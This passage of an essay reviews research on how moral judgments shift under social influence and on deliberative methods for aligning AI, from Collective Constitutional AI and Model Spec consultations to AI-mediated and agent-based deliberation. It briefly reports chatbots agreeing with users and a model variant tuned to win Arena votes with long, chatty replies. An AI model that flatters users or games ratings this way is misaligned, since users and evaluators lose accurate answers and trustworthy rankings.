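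Language models also respond to an audience, even one mentioned only in the post. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, added single sentences to 2,939 posts from the forum and asked four models for verdicts. When the narrator mentioned that most people thought she had overreacted, the models blamed her more. The format of the request mattered more. The researchers compared three formats, including one that asked for a label first and one that gave no instructions, and a model gave the same verdict under all three only 35.7% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

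### Seeing what others think

Chen and colleagues used the forum for the best experiment so far on how other people's opinions change everyday moral verdicts. They showed 2,159 people two of its disputes each. Participants judged whether the poster was at fault and rated their confidence, then saw a summary of Reddit's opinion, without any arguments, and answered again. The summary showed one group how the verdicts had split, another how certain each side had sounded, and a third both. A control group picked a topic for each story instead.

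A judgment "weakened" if the participant changed sides or became less confident. This happened in 5.3% of cases in the control group, 10.6% when people saw the certainty of each side, 15.9% when they saw the split and 12.1% when they saw both. Among people who weren't already at maximum confidence, 8.6% of the control group became more confident, compared with 21% to 26% of the other groups.

The effect is large relative to the control group, but most people didn't change their judgments, and many of the weakened judgments involved only a loss of confidence. More important than the size of the effect is that participants who saw the split weakened their judgments 27.3% of the time when they were in the minority and 7.9% when they were in the majority. Showing people the running totals will therefore tend to make a divided public look more united than it is. Once people could see the split,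 the other side's confidence had no clear effect on them, but their own side's confidence still made them less likely to doubt their judgments.

However, participants weren't randomly assigned to the minority. People who reach an unusual verdict may have misread the story or overlooked something, which might make them quicker to reconsider. Showing different participants different invented splits for the same story would settle this. Ryan and colleagues' study of *The Great Fire* provides some evidence of social influence, since players also followed the crowd when the game displayed other players' choices, though only on ambiguous decisions.

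Changing your mind here isn't necessarily a mistake. If 80% of strangers think you treated your sister badly, you have some reason to reconsider. But the summaries didn't include people's reasons, and once people have adjusted to one another, their verdicts are no longer independent evidence.

### Being seen

Chen and colleagues' participants could see others' opinions but were not watched. *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* (2020) tested the effect of being watched in four experiments with 9,601 people. Participants chose between an equal division of money and one that produced more in total. For some of them, the researchers labelled the equal option "fair". Some also knew that their next partner would see the choice before deciding how much money to trust them with. People were more likely to choose an option with a moral label, but being watched did not significantly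 strengthen that effect. Being watched did make people more responsive to information about what others considered moral.

This last result is the relevant one for forums and social networks, where people are watched and can also see what others approve of. Brady and colleagues (2021) examined 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users for the effect of approval over time. When a user's outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual, that user expressed more outrage afterwards. Twice the usual feedback was associated with a modest increase of 2% to 3% in outrage the next day. In two experiments on a simulated Twitter, 240 people also learned to pick outraged posts when those posts earned more likes.

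People may learn from likes what to post without changing what they believe. This distinction hardly matters for training a model, which learns from what people wrote either way, but it matters a great deal for anyone who wants to treat the posts as moral judgments.

### Voting for chatbots

Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, runs the best-known public vote on AI. A visitor to the website types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site then shows which models wrote the answers. It converts the votes into a public ranking with the same formula that reward models use. Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company, which investors valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026.

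Its own researchers showed in 2024 that style affects the votes. They added the length and formatting of each answer to their statistical model to remove their effect from the ratings. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The site has since made the adjusted ranking its default. The correction is imperfect because a longer answer is sometimes more useful, and the formula treats useful detail and padding the same way.

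Nobody watches Arena voters, and they don't see other people's votes before casting their own. The pressure to please is on the companies whose models they judge. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, and it came second. Its replies were long, chatty and full of emojis. The public version later ranked 32nd. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before launching Llama 4.

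Most Arena prompts aren't moral questions, so these results don't show that style changes moral verdicts. But in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets, Arena's voters leaned most towards agreeable replies when a user's moral claim was wrong. A company that tunes a model to win such votes has a reason to make it agree with users.

### Answers nobody else hears

A person alone with a screen has a clear advantage over a person at a table because she needn't impress anyone. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked university graduates about embarrassing matters such as failed courses, either online or by telephone, and checked the answers against the university's records. People admitted more and answered more accurately online. *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* also credits anonymity with more honest answers,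 but it studies a drawback, which is that some respondents put little effort into a survey.

The claim that people give franker moral verdicts online is partly an extrapolation, because moral opinions can't be checked against a university's records. The extrapolation seems reasonable for topics such as abortion or immigration, where people know which views will offend their neighbours. The confidential questionnaire at the end of a deliberative poll allows some of the same frankness, but a participant who is afraid to voice her real objection during the discussion won't hear a reply to it.

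## Experiments that bring deliberation into AI alignment

Annotators who work alone can be frank, but nobody responds to what they say. Since 2023, AI companies and academic researchers have tried to get participants to exchange reasons, or at least to think more, and a few have trained models on the results. Their methods range from simple votes on one-line rules to group discussions. Some of these discussions now take place between AI agents that represent people who don't take part themselves.

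### A constitution by vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. The sample resembled the country in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, people had submitted statements that were off-topic or made no sense.

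Participants used Polis, a website that shows short statements one at a time, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". They voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on each one, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person, so many participants probably stopped soon after reaching 30.

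Moderators cut the 1,127 submitted statements to 275. To choose among these, the researchers had an algorithm sort participants into groups that voted alike, which produced two groups, A and B. They then scored each statement on what they call *group-aware consensus*:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates protects the smaller group. If 85% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores about 0.72, which was roughly the cut-off. If group A is four times as large as group B, and 95% of A but only 60% of B agree with a statement, then 88% of all participants agree with it, but it scores 0.57 and fails.

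The rule also excludes the disputes that most need discussion. The researchers dropped one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about both. Members of a citizens' assembly could have discussed that disagreement at length, but Polis gave participants no way to reply to one another.

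The process, which Anthropic describes as online deliberation, is closer to quick-click annotation than to an assembly. Participants judged one short text after another, alone, with no briefing on the arguments and no experts to question. It did improve on ordinary annotation because participants could skip a statement or submit their own for others to vote on. They also judged general rules, whereas annotators usually judge individual replies.

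Most of the later experiments only collected opinions, but this one used them to train a model. In Anthropic's method, *Constitutional AI*, a model picks which of two replies better fits a written principle, and its choices replace human preference data. The researchers rewrote the public's statements as principles and trained two small versions of Claude, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, the models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The gap was especially large for disability, perhaps because the public constitution included more about accessibility.

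This experiment compared the public's rules with a company's, so it can't show what discussion would have changed. It may also understate how much the rules matter. Both models trained on the same prompts, which the researchers call "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles had little bearing on any of them. The researchers also had no direct test of how closely either model followed its constitution.

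### Later consultations by the laboratories

OpenAI has since asked participants for more thought about each item. Its Model Spec, the equivalent of a constitution, is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and in August 2025 OpenAI published results from a group of about that size in 19 countries. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible replies, explained the ranking, and then rated and wrote criteria for a good reply.

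OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to the Spec, and the model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The company changed the Spec in response to some of these disagreements and deferred or rejected other proposed changes. It did not train a separate model on the public's answers for comparison.

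The deliberation in this process took place inside OpenAI, where staff weighed the crowd's preferences against safety policy and planned products. The company didn't check its final proposals with the participants. It lists "more time for deliberation" among the improvements that future studies need, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback of this kind.

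*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 of the study's criteria as a separate dataset, covering 986 requests. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Under one criterion, the model should state a clear moral objection, while under another it should use a neutral tone that doesn't scold. A ranking alone would have hidden that disagreement. But participants never saw each other's criteria, so they couldn't be persuaded by each other's reasons.

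To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the requests. The reply that better satisfied the criteria won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs. This is a reasonable test of whether the criteria explain people's rankings, but a poor test of whether they capture considered judgments, because the standard is another set of rankings. If people's reasons were wiser than their first impressions, any mismatch between the two would count against the reasons. The team used the criteria to compare existing models and did not train a model on them.

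Anthropic's current constitution has a different origin. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models among the authors and thank colleagues and external reviewers, but their acknowledgements mention no public vote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, objects that a team in San Francisco chose the values of a model that people use in dozens of countries. It adds that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

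### Thinking harder alone

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman looked for the values behind people's preferences. They gave a representative sample of 500 Americans three deliberately divisive questions, including how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what to pay attention to when giving the advice and wrote up the answer as a value. Participants then read short stories in which someone moved from one value to another in the same situation, and said whether that person had become wiser.

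In one such story, an adviser might start by telling the girl what her church teaches and later come to ask which parts of her faith matter most to her. If participants judge the later approach wiser, an arrow runs from the first value to the second. The *moral graph* is the network of these arrows, and the values at the top are those that participants judged wiser than the alternatives.

About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and about as many thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked first. These figures measure satisfaction. The method collects values and does not ask for a verdict before and after the interview, so it does not show how many people changed their answer. The researchers proposed the graph as a training target but did not train a model on it.

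Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, recorded how many participants went back to revise their comments. They asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo in Canada whether a character in a simulated orchard was behaving respectfully, and gave nine others crash scenarios adapted from the Moral Machine. Each participant commented on a few cases. The researchers then used a language model to guess which features the participant was relying on and suggest others to consider. After replying, participants could return to the start and revise their comments. Seven of the 21 did so in the orchard study, but only one of the nine did in the crash study.

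The same language model, GPT-3.5, then predicted the participant's verdicts on new cases with the whole conversation in its prompt. It was not trained on the conversations. Its predictions were right 68% of the time in the orchard study and 65% in the crash study. A version that had the participant's explanations but no reflective dialogue scored 59% and 53%. Guessing would score about 50%. The orchard figures correct for one verdict being more common than the other.

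These gains are hard to interpret because participants gave the test verdicts after the dialogue. If the model asks a participant whether it matters that the character picked up rubbish before taking apples, she may start to care about that, and a model given the exchange will then predict her verdicts better. The dialogue may have helped her express a standard she already held or given her a new one. Verdicts alone also allowed good predictions. A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's crash verdicts predicted the rest with 79% accuracy, although it needed far more examples than the six used in the dialogue.

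In *reflexive annotation*, workers consider how their background affects their judgment. For *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 online workers, who spent an average of 32 minutes on just two advertisements, one for a job and one for a beauty product. The workers rated how fair each advertisement was, highlighted the passages that had influenced them, and tagged each passage with a part of their identity, such as gender or class. One woman had rated the job advertisement very fair, but on a second look she noticed that it required native English speakers, which could exclude people who speak English perfectly as a second language.

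Her revised judgment was clearly better informed, because she had found something in the text that she had missed at first. Arzberger and colleagues report that some workers revised their views but don't say how many. They had no comparison group and trained no model. The workers' first ratings weren't quick judgments, because they had already spent time listing their ethnicity, gender and abilities and thinking about how these had affected their lives. An exercise like that may also suggest to people that their identity should explain their answer. Some workers put little effort into it, writing a single word or an unrelated comment.

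*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of changed answers, but from only five people, all computer science graduate students. Each student chose a controversial request from OpenAI's study, took about ten minutes to rank four replies, then described the ideal reply and what it had to get right. They then spent about 35 minutes exploring a tree of possible lines of reasoning that a language model had written in advance. An early branch might concern what the user is trying to achieve, and later branches whether helping would hurt anyone and how to word a refusal. The students marked whole paths as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable.

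Afterwards, two of the five changed their ideal reply and three kept theirs. One of the two had wanted an answer about skin-whitening products to open with their harms, but now preferred to open with history and let the user choose what to explore. The other added a second ideal reply to a question about whether homosexuality is a sin. The three who kept theirs all added something to their description of good behaviour. One of them, judging a request to polish an essay praising colonisation, had decided that helping would be fine for a class exercise, then realised that anyone could claim to be doing one and went back to refusing.

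Comparing that student's replies before and after would show no change, although the student ended with a better reason. Confidence did not indicate how much people had thought, since it rose for three students and fell for two. One student said that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident."

All five students ranked the replies first, so practice and extra time could explain some of the changes. The tree also showed them possible replies that the ranking task had not. There is also no baseline for how often people would revise an answer without the exercise, and ordinary annotators often rate similar replies inconsistently. Ye and colleagues suggest that the marked paths could help train a model but did not try it.

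### Groups with a human or an AI mediator

People reflecting alone can't hear an objection from someone with a different life, but people in a focus group can. For STELA, a Google DeepMind project, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held focus groups with four historically underrepresented communities in the United States. Participants discussed what was wrong with replies from language models, and the researchers turned their concerns into rules for how a model should behave. The project was designed to find out what these communities cared about. It didn't have similar people rate the same replies alone, so it can't show what the discussion added, and it produced rules but not a trained model.

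The Habermas Machine, also from Google DeepMind, replaces the human moderator with software. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that public decisions get their legitimacy from open discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues describe experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picked the draft with the best predicted support. Members criticised that draft, and the machine revised it.

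Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and they found the machine's statements clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together. The team replicated the findings with a sample that resembled the British population.

In this experiment, researchers trained a model on answers from people taking part in a deliberative process. But they trained it to write statements that a group would endorse, which is a different skill from judging what is right. The group's members also wrote to the model instead of talking to one another, so its output determined how much of each person's objection reached the others.

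Some people may also stay away from a discussion that software runs. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described tasks such as checking facts or summarising arguments to 1,850 Germans, who were told at random that either an AI or a person would do them. Those told it would be an AI were less interested in joining the discussion and expected it to be worse. They were reacting to a description, so trying such a system might change their minds. The effect was weaker among people who saw more benefits in AI. If that carries over to real events, an AI-moderated discussion about AI would attract too many AI supporters.

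### Agents that deliberate for people

Even with an AI mediator, participants have to read, write and come back. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website that removes most of that work by giving each user an AI agent that takes part on their behalf. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions that its notes seem to cover, writes an opinion for the user and ranks statements that the agents have proposed. A voting rule picks the winner by comparing the statements in pairs. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions.

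By May 2026 Habermolt had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site's own system and had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Many of the other 83 probably never looked, though their agents may have represented them perfectly. People who don't read the discussion can't learn from it, so an unrevised opinion doesn't show whether the user would still hold it after considering objections.

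The agents also sounded alike. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same four words. Low and colleagues scored how similar opinions in the same discussion were, with 1 meaning identical in meaning. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 for those written after the agent interviewed the user on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already have more distinctive views. Still, the difference suggests that agents fill gaps in their notes with the language model's own views. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

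The team compared ten ways of producing a final statement from the agents' opinions. No method did best on both measures. Statements that agents recognised as their own tended to be vague, while specific ones lost support. Other language models scored the statements, so users might have judged them differently. The researchers trained no model on the discussions and had no users debate the same questions themselves.

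Groups of AI agents also change their views differently from groups of people. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reviews 1,980 simulated discussions, each between five agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents' arguments were as respectful and well justified as people's. To see whether they had reasoned together, he used the *Deliberative Reason Index*, which political scientists developed for assemblies. Members rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For every pair of members, one correlation (ρ) measures how alike their views on the considerations are, and another how alike their policy rankings are:

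DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |ρ(considerations) − ρ(policies)|

If two members' views on the considerations correlate at 0.8 but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.3, the gap is 0.5 and the index for that pair is 0. If both correlations were 0.3, the index would be 1, even though the two members disagree about a lot. A high score therefore means that disagreements over policy reflect disagreements over the considerations behind it.

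The agents' scores rose only slightly, and mostly on practical topics rather than ethically contested ones. The agents also began with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. People's views usually move closer together during an assembly, but the agents' views moved apart. Part of this contrast may arise because five agents that start out nearly identical have little room to converge. Flechtner concludes that language models can support human deliberation but that the evidence doesn't justify letting them deliberate in people's place. Habermolt's agents at least start from interviews with real people, though the agents' similar opinions suggest that much of the variety among those people gets lost.

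### Do chatbots change minds the way deliberation does?

Millions of people already discuss political and moral questions with chatbots, and a company might want to know whether its model influences them for the better. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as the standard for judging this influence. It uses 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the American part of Meta's forum on chatbots. The other three covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting reform.

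The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

On proposals where opinion had shifted during the polls, it tended to shift the same way after a conversation about the topic. This held for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and for the other three polls (p = 0.02). Among people who had talked about travel, there was no detectable link. The contrast gives some support to the idea that the content of the conversation mattered, but the travel group was a third the size of the other, so its averages were noisier. Also, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other doesn't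 prove that the two groups differ.

The spread of opinion, however, narrowed in the polls and widened after the chats, although the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls but hardly changed after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots agree with their users more than a stranger from the other party would. They didn't test this, but it fits other researchers' findings on sycophancy.

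The case for using polls as a standard is that people who disagree about taxes can still agree on what a fair discussion looks like. But the benchmark measures which way the average opinion moved, not whether the discussion was fair. Participants in the 2021 climate poll moved towards doing more about climate change on nearly every question, so a chatbot that bullied its users into supporting solar power would match them well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that different kinds of influence can produce similar shifts, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

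The shifts in the polls are also an imperfect measure of the effect of deliberation. The benchmark uses the change between the first and last surveys, but the control group in Meta's forum showed that some of this change would have happened anyway. The models had also probably learned from many of the arguments in the organisers' briefings. If a briefing leans one way because most published writing on the subject does, a chatbot could lean the same way and score well.

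A chatbot might also do better than a poll by mentioning an important fact that the briefing left out. If this moved opinion in the opposite direction, the chatbot would score worse on the benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues recommend looking into large differences one by one. That seems the right use for the benchmark, since a large difference gives a company a reason to read the conversations. A chatbot could still match the poll results without having persuaded people fairly.

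Most of the 65 proposals concern matters such as hydrogen fuel, ranked-choice voting and which sources a chatbot should cite. Few are moral questions of the kind that annotators answer, such as whether people may use a chatbot to help with their relationships if the other person doesn't know.

### What a direct comparison would need

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to answer the same moral questions either quickly or after deliberation and then compared models trained on each group's answers. Four include parts of this design.

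| Experiment | Answers to the same items before and after more thought? | Random assignment? | Models compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | No | No | Yes, trained on public or company rules |
| Blair and colleagues | Only for people who went back to revise | No | Yes, prompted with or without the dialogue |
| Ye and colleagues | Yes, one request per person | No, the ranking always came first | No |
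| Hewitt and colleagues | Yes, but mostly on policy | Yes, to a chat about the topic or about travel | No |

A study that combined these parts would randomly assign people from one pool to at least four groups. The first would answer quickly. The second would think alone for as long as the fourth group takes, the third would do the same with a briefing, and the fourth would have the briefing and a discussion. Comparing each group with the next would separate the effects of time, information and discussion. Everyone would need the same answer options, including "neither" and "unsure". Otherwise the researchers might mistake an effect of different options for an effect of deliberation.

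Deliberation is slow, but a large AI company could afford a useful study. Suppose 1,000 people meet in 100 groups of ten and spend 15 minutes on each case. In eight hours, each group gets through 32 cases, which gives 32,000 judgments. That is a small dataset by commercial standards but probably enough to adjust an existing reward model. At the £9 an hour that Arzberger and colleagues paid, the participants would cost £72,000. At the same rate, quick annotators who took 30 seconds per case would produce as many judgments for £2,400.

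These 32,000 judgments would carry less information than 32,000 independent ones, because people who have talked to one another tend to give similar answers. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 deliberators provide about as much information as 690 people who answered independently. Several groups should also judge each case, so that one persuasive speaker can't settle it. With four groups per case, the study would cover 800 cases.

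The researchers would then train the same starting model several times on each set of answers, since training runs on identical data can also give different results. They should compare the models once with the same number of judgments from each method, to show whether deliberators' answers are better training data, and once with the same budget for each, to show which method a company should buy. The second comparison matters because £72,000 would buy either 960,000 quick judgments or 32,000 considered ones.

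A model trained on quick answers will probably look best when tested against quick answers, so new people should judge a fresh set of cases both quickly and after deliberation. The researchers would also need to check how strongly each model prefers one reply to another, since Wu found that a reward model can lose much of its signal while still choosing most of the same replies. If the model trained on quick answers predicted the new deliberated verdicts as well as the model trained on deliberation did, a company could keep the cheaper method for cases of that kind.

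## Which judgments should count?

The four-group study would show whether deliberation changes what a model learns, but not which of the resulting models is better. If quick and deliberated answers lead to different models, a company has to decide which answers deserve more weight.

The case for siding with the deliberators has four steps:

1. Judgments that people form under good conditions deserve more weight than judgments they form under bad ones.
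2. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies provide good conditions.
3. Games, annotation tasks and feedback buttons don't.
4. Developers should therefore use deliberative data to choose rules and train models.

Even if people who deliberate make better judgments, it doesn't follow that their answers should decide how a model treats everyone else.

### Considered judgments as a starting point

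In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls made considered judgments part of a method he called *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose someone thinks it wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five people, but also believes that one should always save the most lives. She can't keep both views. She might amend the principle so that it forbids using a person as a tool, or decide that her verdict on the footbridge was just squeamishness. She then tries the result on other cases and keeps adjusting until her principles and judgments agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that in the *wide* version, which Rawls favoured, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics.

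Only considered judgments may enter the process. By 1971 Rawls had relaxed his conditions for these, requiring that the person be able to reach the right decision, be calm enough to do so, and have no motive to get it wrong. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) describes this as a weak filter, because it removes judgments with an obvious source of error but gives no positive reason to believe the rest.

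This supports giving considered judgments more weight, other things being equal, but not treating the answers on a deliberative poll's final questionnaire as correct. For Rawls, a considered judgment is a starting point that a person may later overturn.

The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that the weak filter is too permissive. Someone could be calm, disinterested and confident, and still believe that morality requires people to kill at random now and then. If she adjusted all her other beliefs to fit this one, she would reach an equilibrium. Kelly and McGrath conclude that we need an independent way to tell which starting judgments are reasonable, and that this would accomplish most of what Rawls's method is supposed to do.

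Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that she couldn't just keep the belief and adjust everything else to fit it. She would have to answer the arguments against random killing and reconcile the belief with her other beliefs, for example about human rights. They think it very unlikely that she would still hold the belief after doing this, and that if she did, she would be able to explain why it had wrongly seemed absurd. They accept that it would then be reasonable for her to hold it.

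That is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't carry over to a dataset. Participants in a deliberative poll never have to make their answers consistent with one another, let alone with the best arguments in moral philosophy. Real examples are also less outlandish than random killing. In 1849 the essayist Thomas Carlyle, who owned no slaves, argued that Black people in the West Indies should be forced to work. John Stuart Mill published a rebuttal the next month, but Carlyle, who had the time, the information and the opposing case, reissued his essay in a longer version in 1853.

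Better conditions can make a shared mistake look more popular. Suppose 70% of the public sincerely hold a mistaken view. If a fifth of quick answers are random taps, the quick data will show 66% support for it. If deliberation stops people from answering carelessly but changes nobody's mind, measured support will rise to 70%.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop the filter, because it can also exclude too much. Rawls left out judgments that people make hesitantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with far-right views who is somewhat drawn to equality but has little confidence in that judgment. The filter would exclude the one judgment that might have changed his mind. A company that discards annotators' hesitant or unstable ratings runs the same risk.

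### A lawyer or a judge

Giving people good conditions for thinking helps only if their thinking affects their judgment. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, doubts that it usually does. He describes how people react to a story about a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people immediately say this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the pair will be hurt, though nobody in the story is. Many end up saying they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. Haidt compares them to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

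If he's right, a considered judgment may be a quick judgment with a more persuasive justification added afterward. This description fits Wu's annotators, who fluently praised replies they had rejected.

But Haidt's theory leaves room for deliberation. He thinks people rarely overturn their own verdicts by reasoning in private, but that they do change one another's, because an argument can trigger a new intuition in the listener. A weekend of discussion could therefore change people's judgments much more than a weekend of thinking alone, which should have little effect. The experiments roughly match this prediction. Extra time barely moved verdicts on trolley problems, while Tanzanians who discussed gas policy changed their opinions and those who only watched the documentary didn't. However, Haidt also thinks people pick up their friends' judgments without hearing any argument, so a changed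 verdict needn't reflect a good reason. Where both sides start with strong and opposite feelings, as on abortion, he expects arguments to have little effect or to drive people further apart.

Haidt says he is describing how people judge, not how they should. He cites evidence that following moral intuitions can lead to disastrous public policy. So his theory gives no reason to trust quick answers more, but it does support designing discussions in which people have to do something besides defend their first reaction, such as state the other side's case.

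Critics think Haidt underrates reasoning. Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, point out that a teacher's anger at a student who missed an exam can turn to sympathy when she learns of a death in his family. The sympathy is automatic, but it depends on what she has learned. They add that people have no ready-made gut reaction to many questions, such as whether graduate students should be allowed to unionise. The same seems true of whether a chatbot should remember what its users tell it. In *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum*, Haidt complained that other critics had attacked a version of his theory with no role for reasoning. The remaining dispute is mostly about how often reasoning matters.

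Whether people can explain a moral judgment may also depend on the principle behind it. Cushman, Young and Hauser tested three principles that guide people's verdicts: that harming someone by acting is worse than by failing to act, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it. When people explained their verdicts, they generally cited the principles about action and contact but not the one about means and side effects. Like clicks, then, the reasons people give are an incomplete record of what drives their judgments.

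### Fast and right, slow and self-serving

Suppose an annotator spent ten years answering calls at a domestic violence helpline. She sees a chatbot advise a woman to share her phone's location with her boyfriend so that he'll stop worrying, and marks the reply as harmful within three seconds. She has heard many callers describe how a controlling partner used location sharing to monitor them. Another annotator might rate the same reply as kind and practical just as quickly.

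Pizarro and Bloom's account explains the difference, since earlier thinking can shape later intuitions. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, similarly argues that automatic judgments may reflect earlier moral reflection. The helpline worker deliberated years ago. A quick format is a poor setting for forming a judgment, but some annotators have already formed one. If a dataset records response times but not experience, researchers can't use it to tell the two annotators apart.

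People who think carefully can still favour their own interests. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of evidence from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student in each pair acted for the injured man and the other for the driver. Both predicted what a judge would award, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Their predictions differed by about $18,500 on average when they knew their side before reading the evidence, and by about $7,000 when they learned it afterwards. Despite having plenty of information and a reason to be accurate, students who already had a side seem to have read the evidence in its favour.

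A deliberative poll gives participants briefings and access to opposing experts, which should make one-sided reading harder, but it doesn't remove their stake in the outcome. The residents who discussed tax-sharing near New Haven lived in towns that stood to gain or lose from it.

Excluding everyone with a stake would be a mistake, though. Rechnitzer and Schmidt discuss the judgment that a person of colour should not receive less consideration because of their colour. A person of colour has an obvious interest in this, so a strict reading of Rawls would exclude her judgment. A more sensible test is whether she would still hold it if it didn't affect her. Similarly, organisers could record each participant's stake and check whether the verdict depends on it, instead of deciding in advance whose stake is too large.

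People also disagree about which conditions are good for making moral judgments. Pizarro and Bloom recount that after the Second World War, Belgians wanted to try collaborators quickly, because they knew from the previous war that punishments became milder as people calmed down. Rawls would have preferred calm judges. But a Belgian could answer that anger kept people's attention on what the collaborators had done, and that later sentences were milder more because people had forgotten than because they were judging more fairly.

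### Who has to defer to whom?

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts that deliberation improves judgments but denies that this gives a small group the right to decide for everyone. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) examines proposals to let deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies make binding decisions without a public vote. Supporters say these groups can be trusted because deliberation filters out ill-informed opinions and because a random sample mirrors the population, but Lafont argues that these two reasons undermine each other.

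If the group should decide because its judgments are better, it's unclear why its members should be typical citizens. Foreign experts might judge better still, and organisers could exclude people who are likely to be biased, as courts do when they select juries. Taken far enough, the argument also counts against elections, in which millions vote without deliberating. If instead the group should decide because its members are like everyone else, deliberation undermines that reason by changing them. The sample resembles the public at first, but after a weekend on the issue it resembles only a hypothetical public that has done the same. A citizen who stayed at home can't know whether she would have joined the new majority or the people who still disagreed. Lafont calls accepting the result anyway *blind deference*, and in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy* she argues that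 a system which expects it can't count as self-government.

Fishkin replies that the deference need not be blind. He cites a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan on replacing the state pension with individual investment funds. Support fell from 69% to 29%, and the reason was easy to identify. Once people understood the plan, they didn't want to bear the investment risk themselves. Fishkin argues that the government has to choose some policy, and that it makes more sense to follow the informed majority than the uninformed one. Nobody would want a jury to convict on a vote taken before the trial. He also hopes that mass deliberation will eventually leave few people out.

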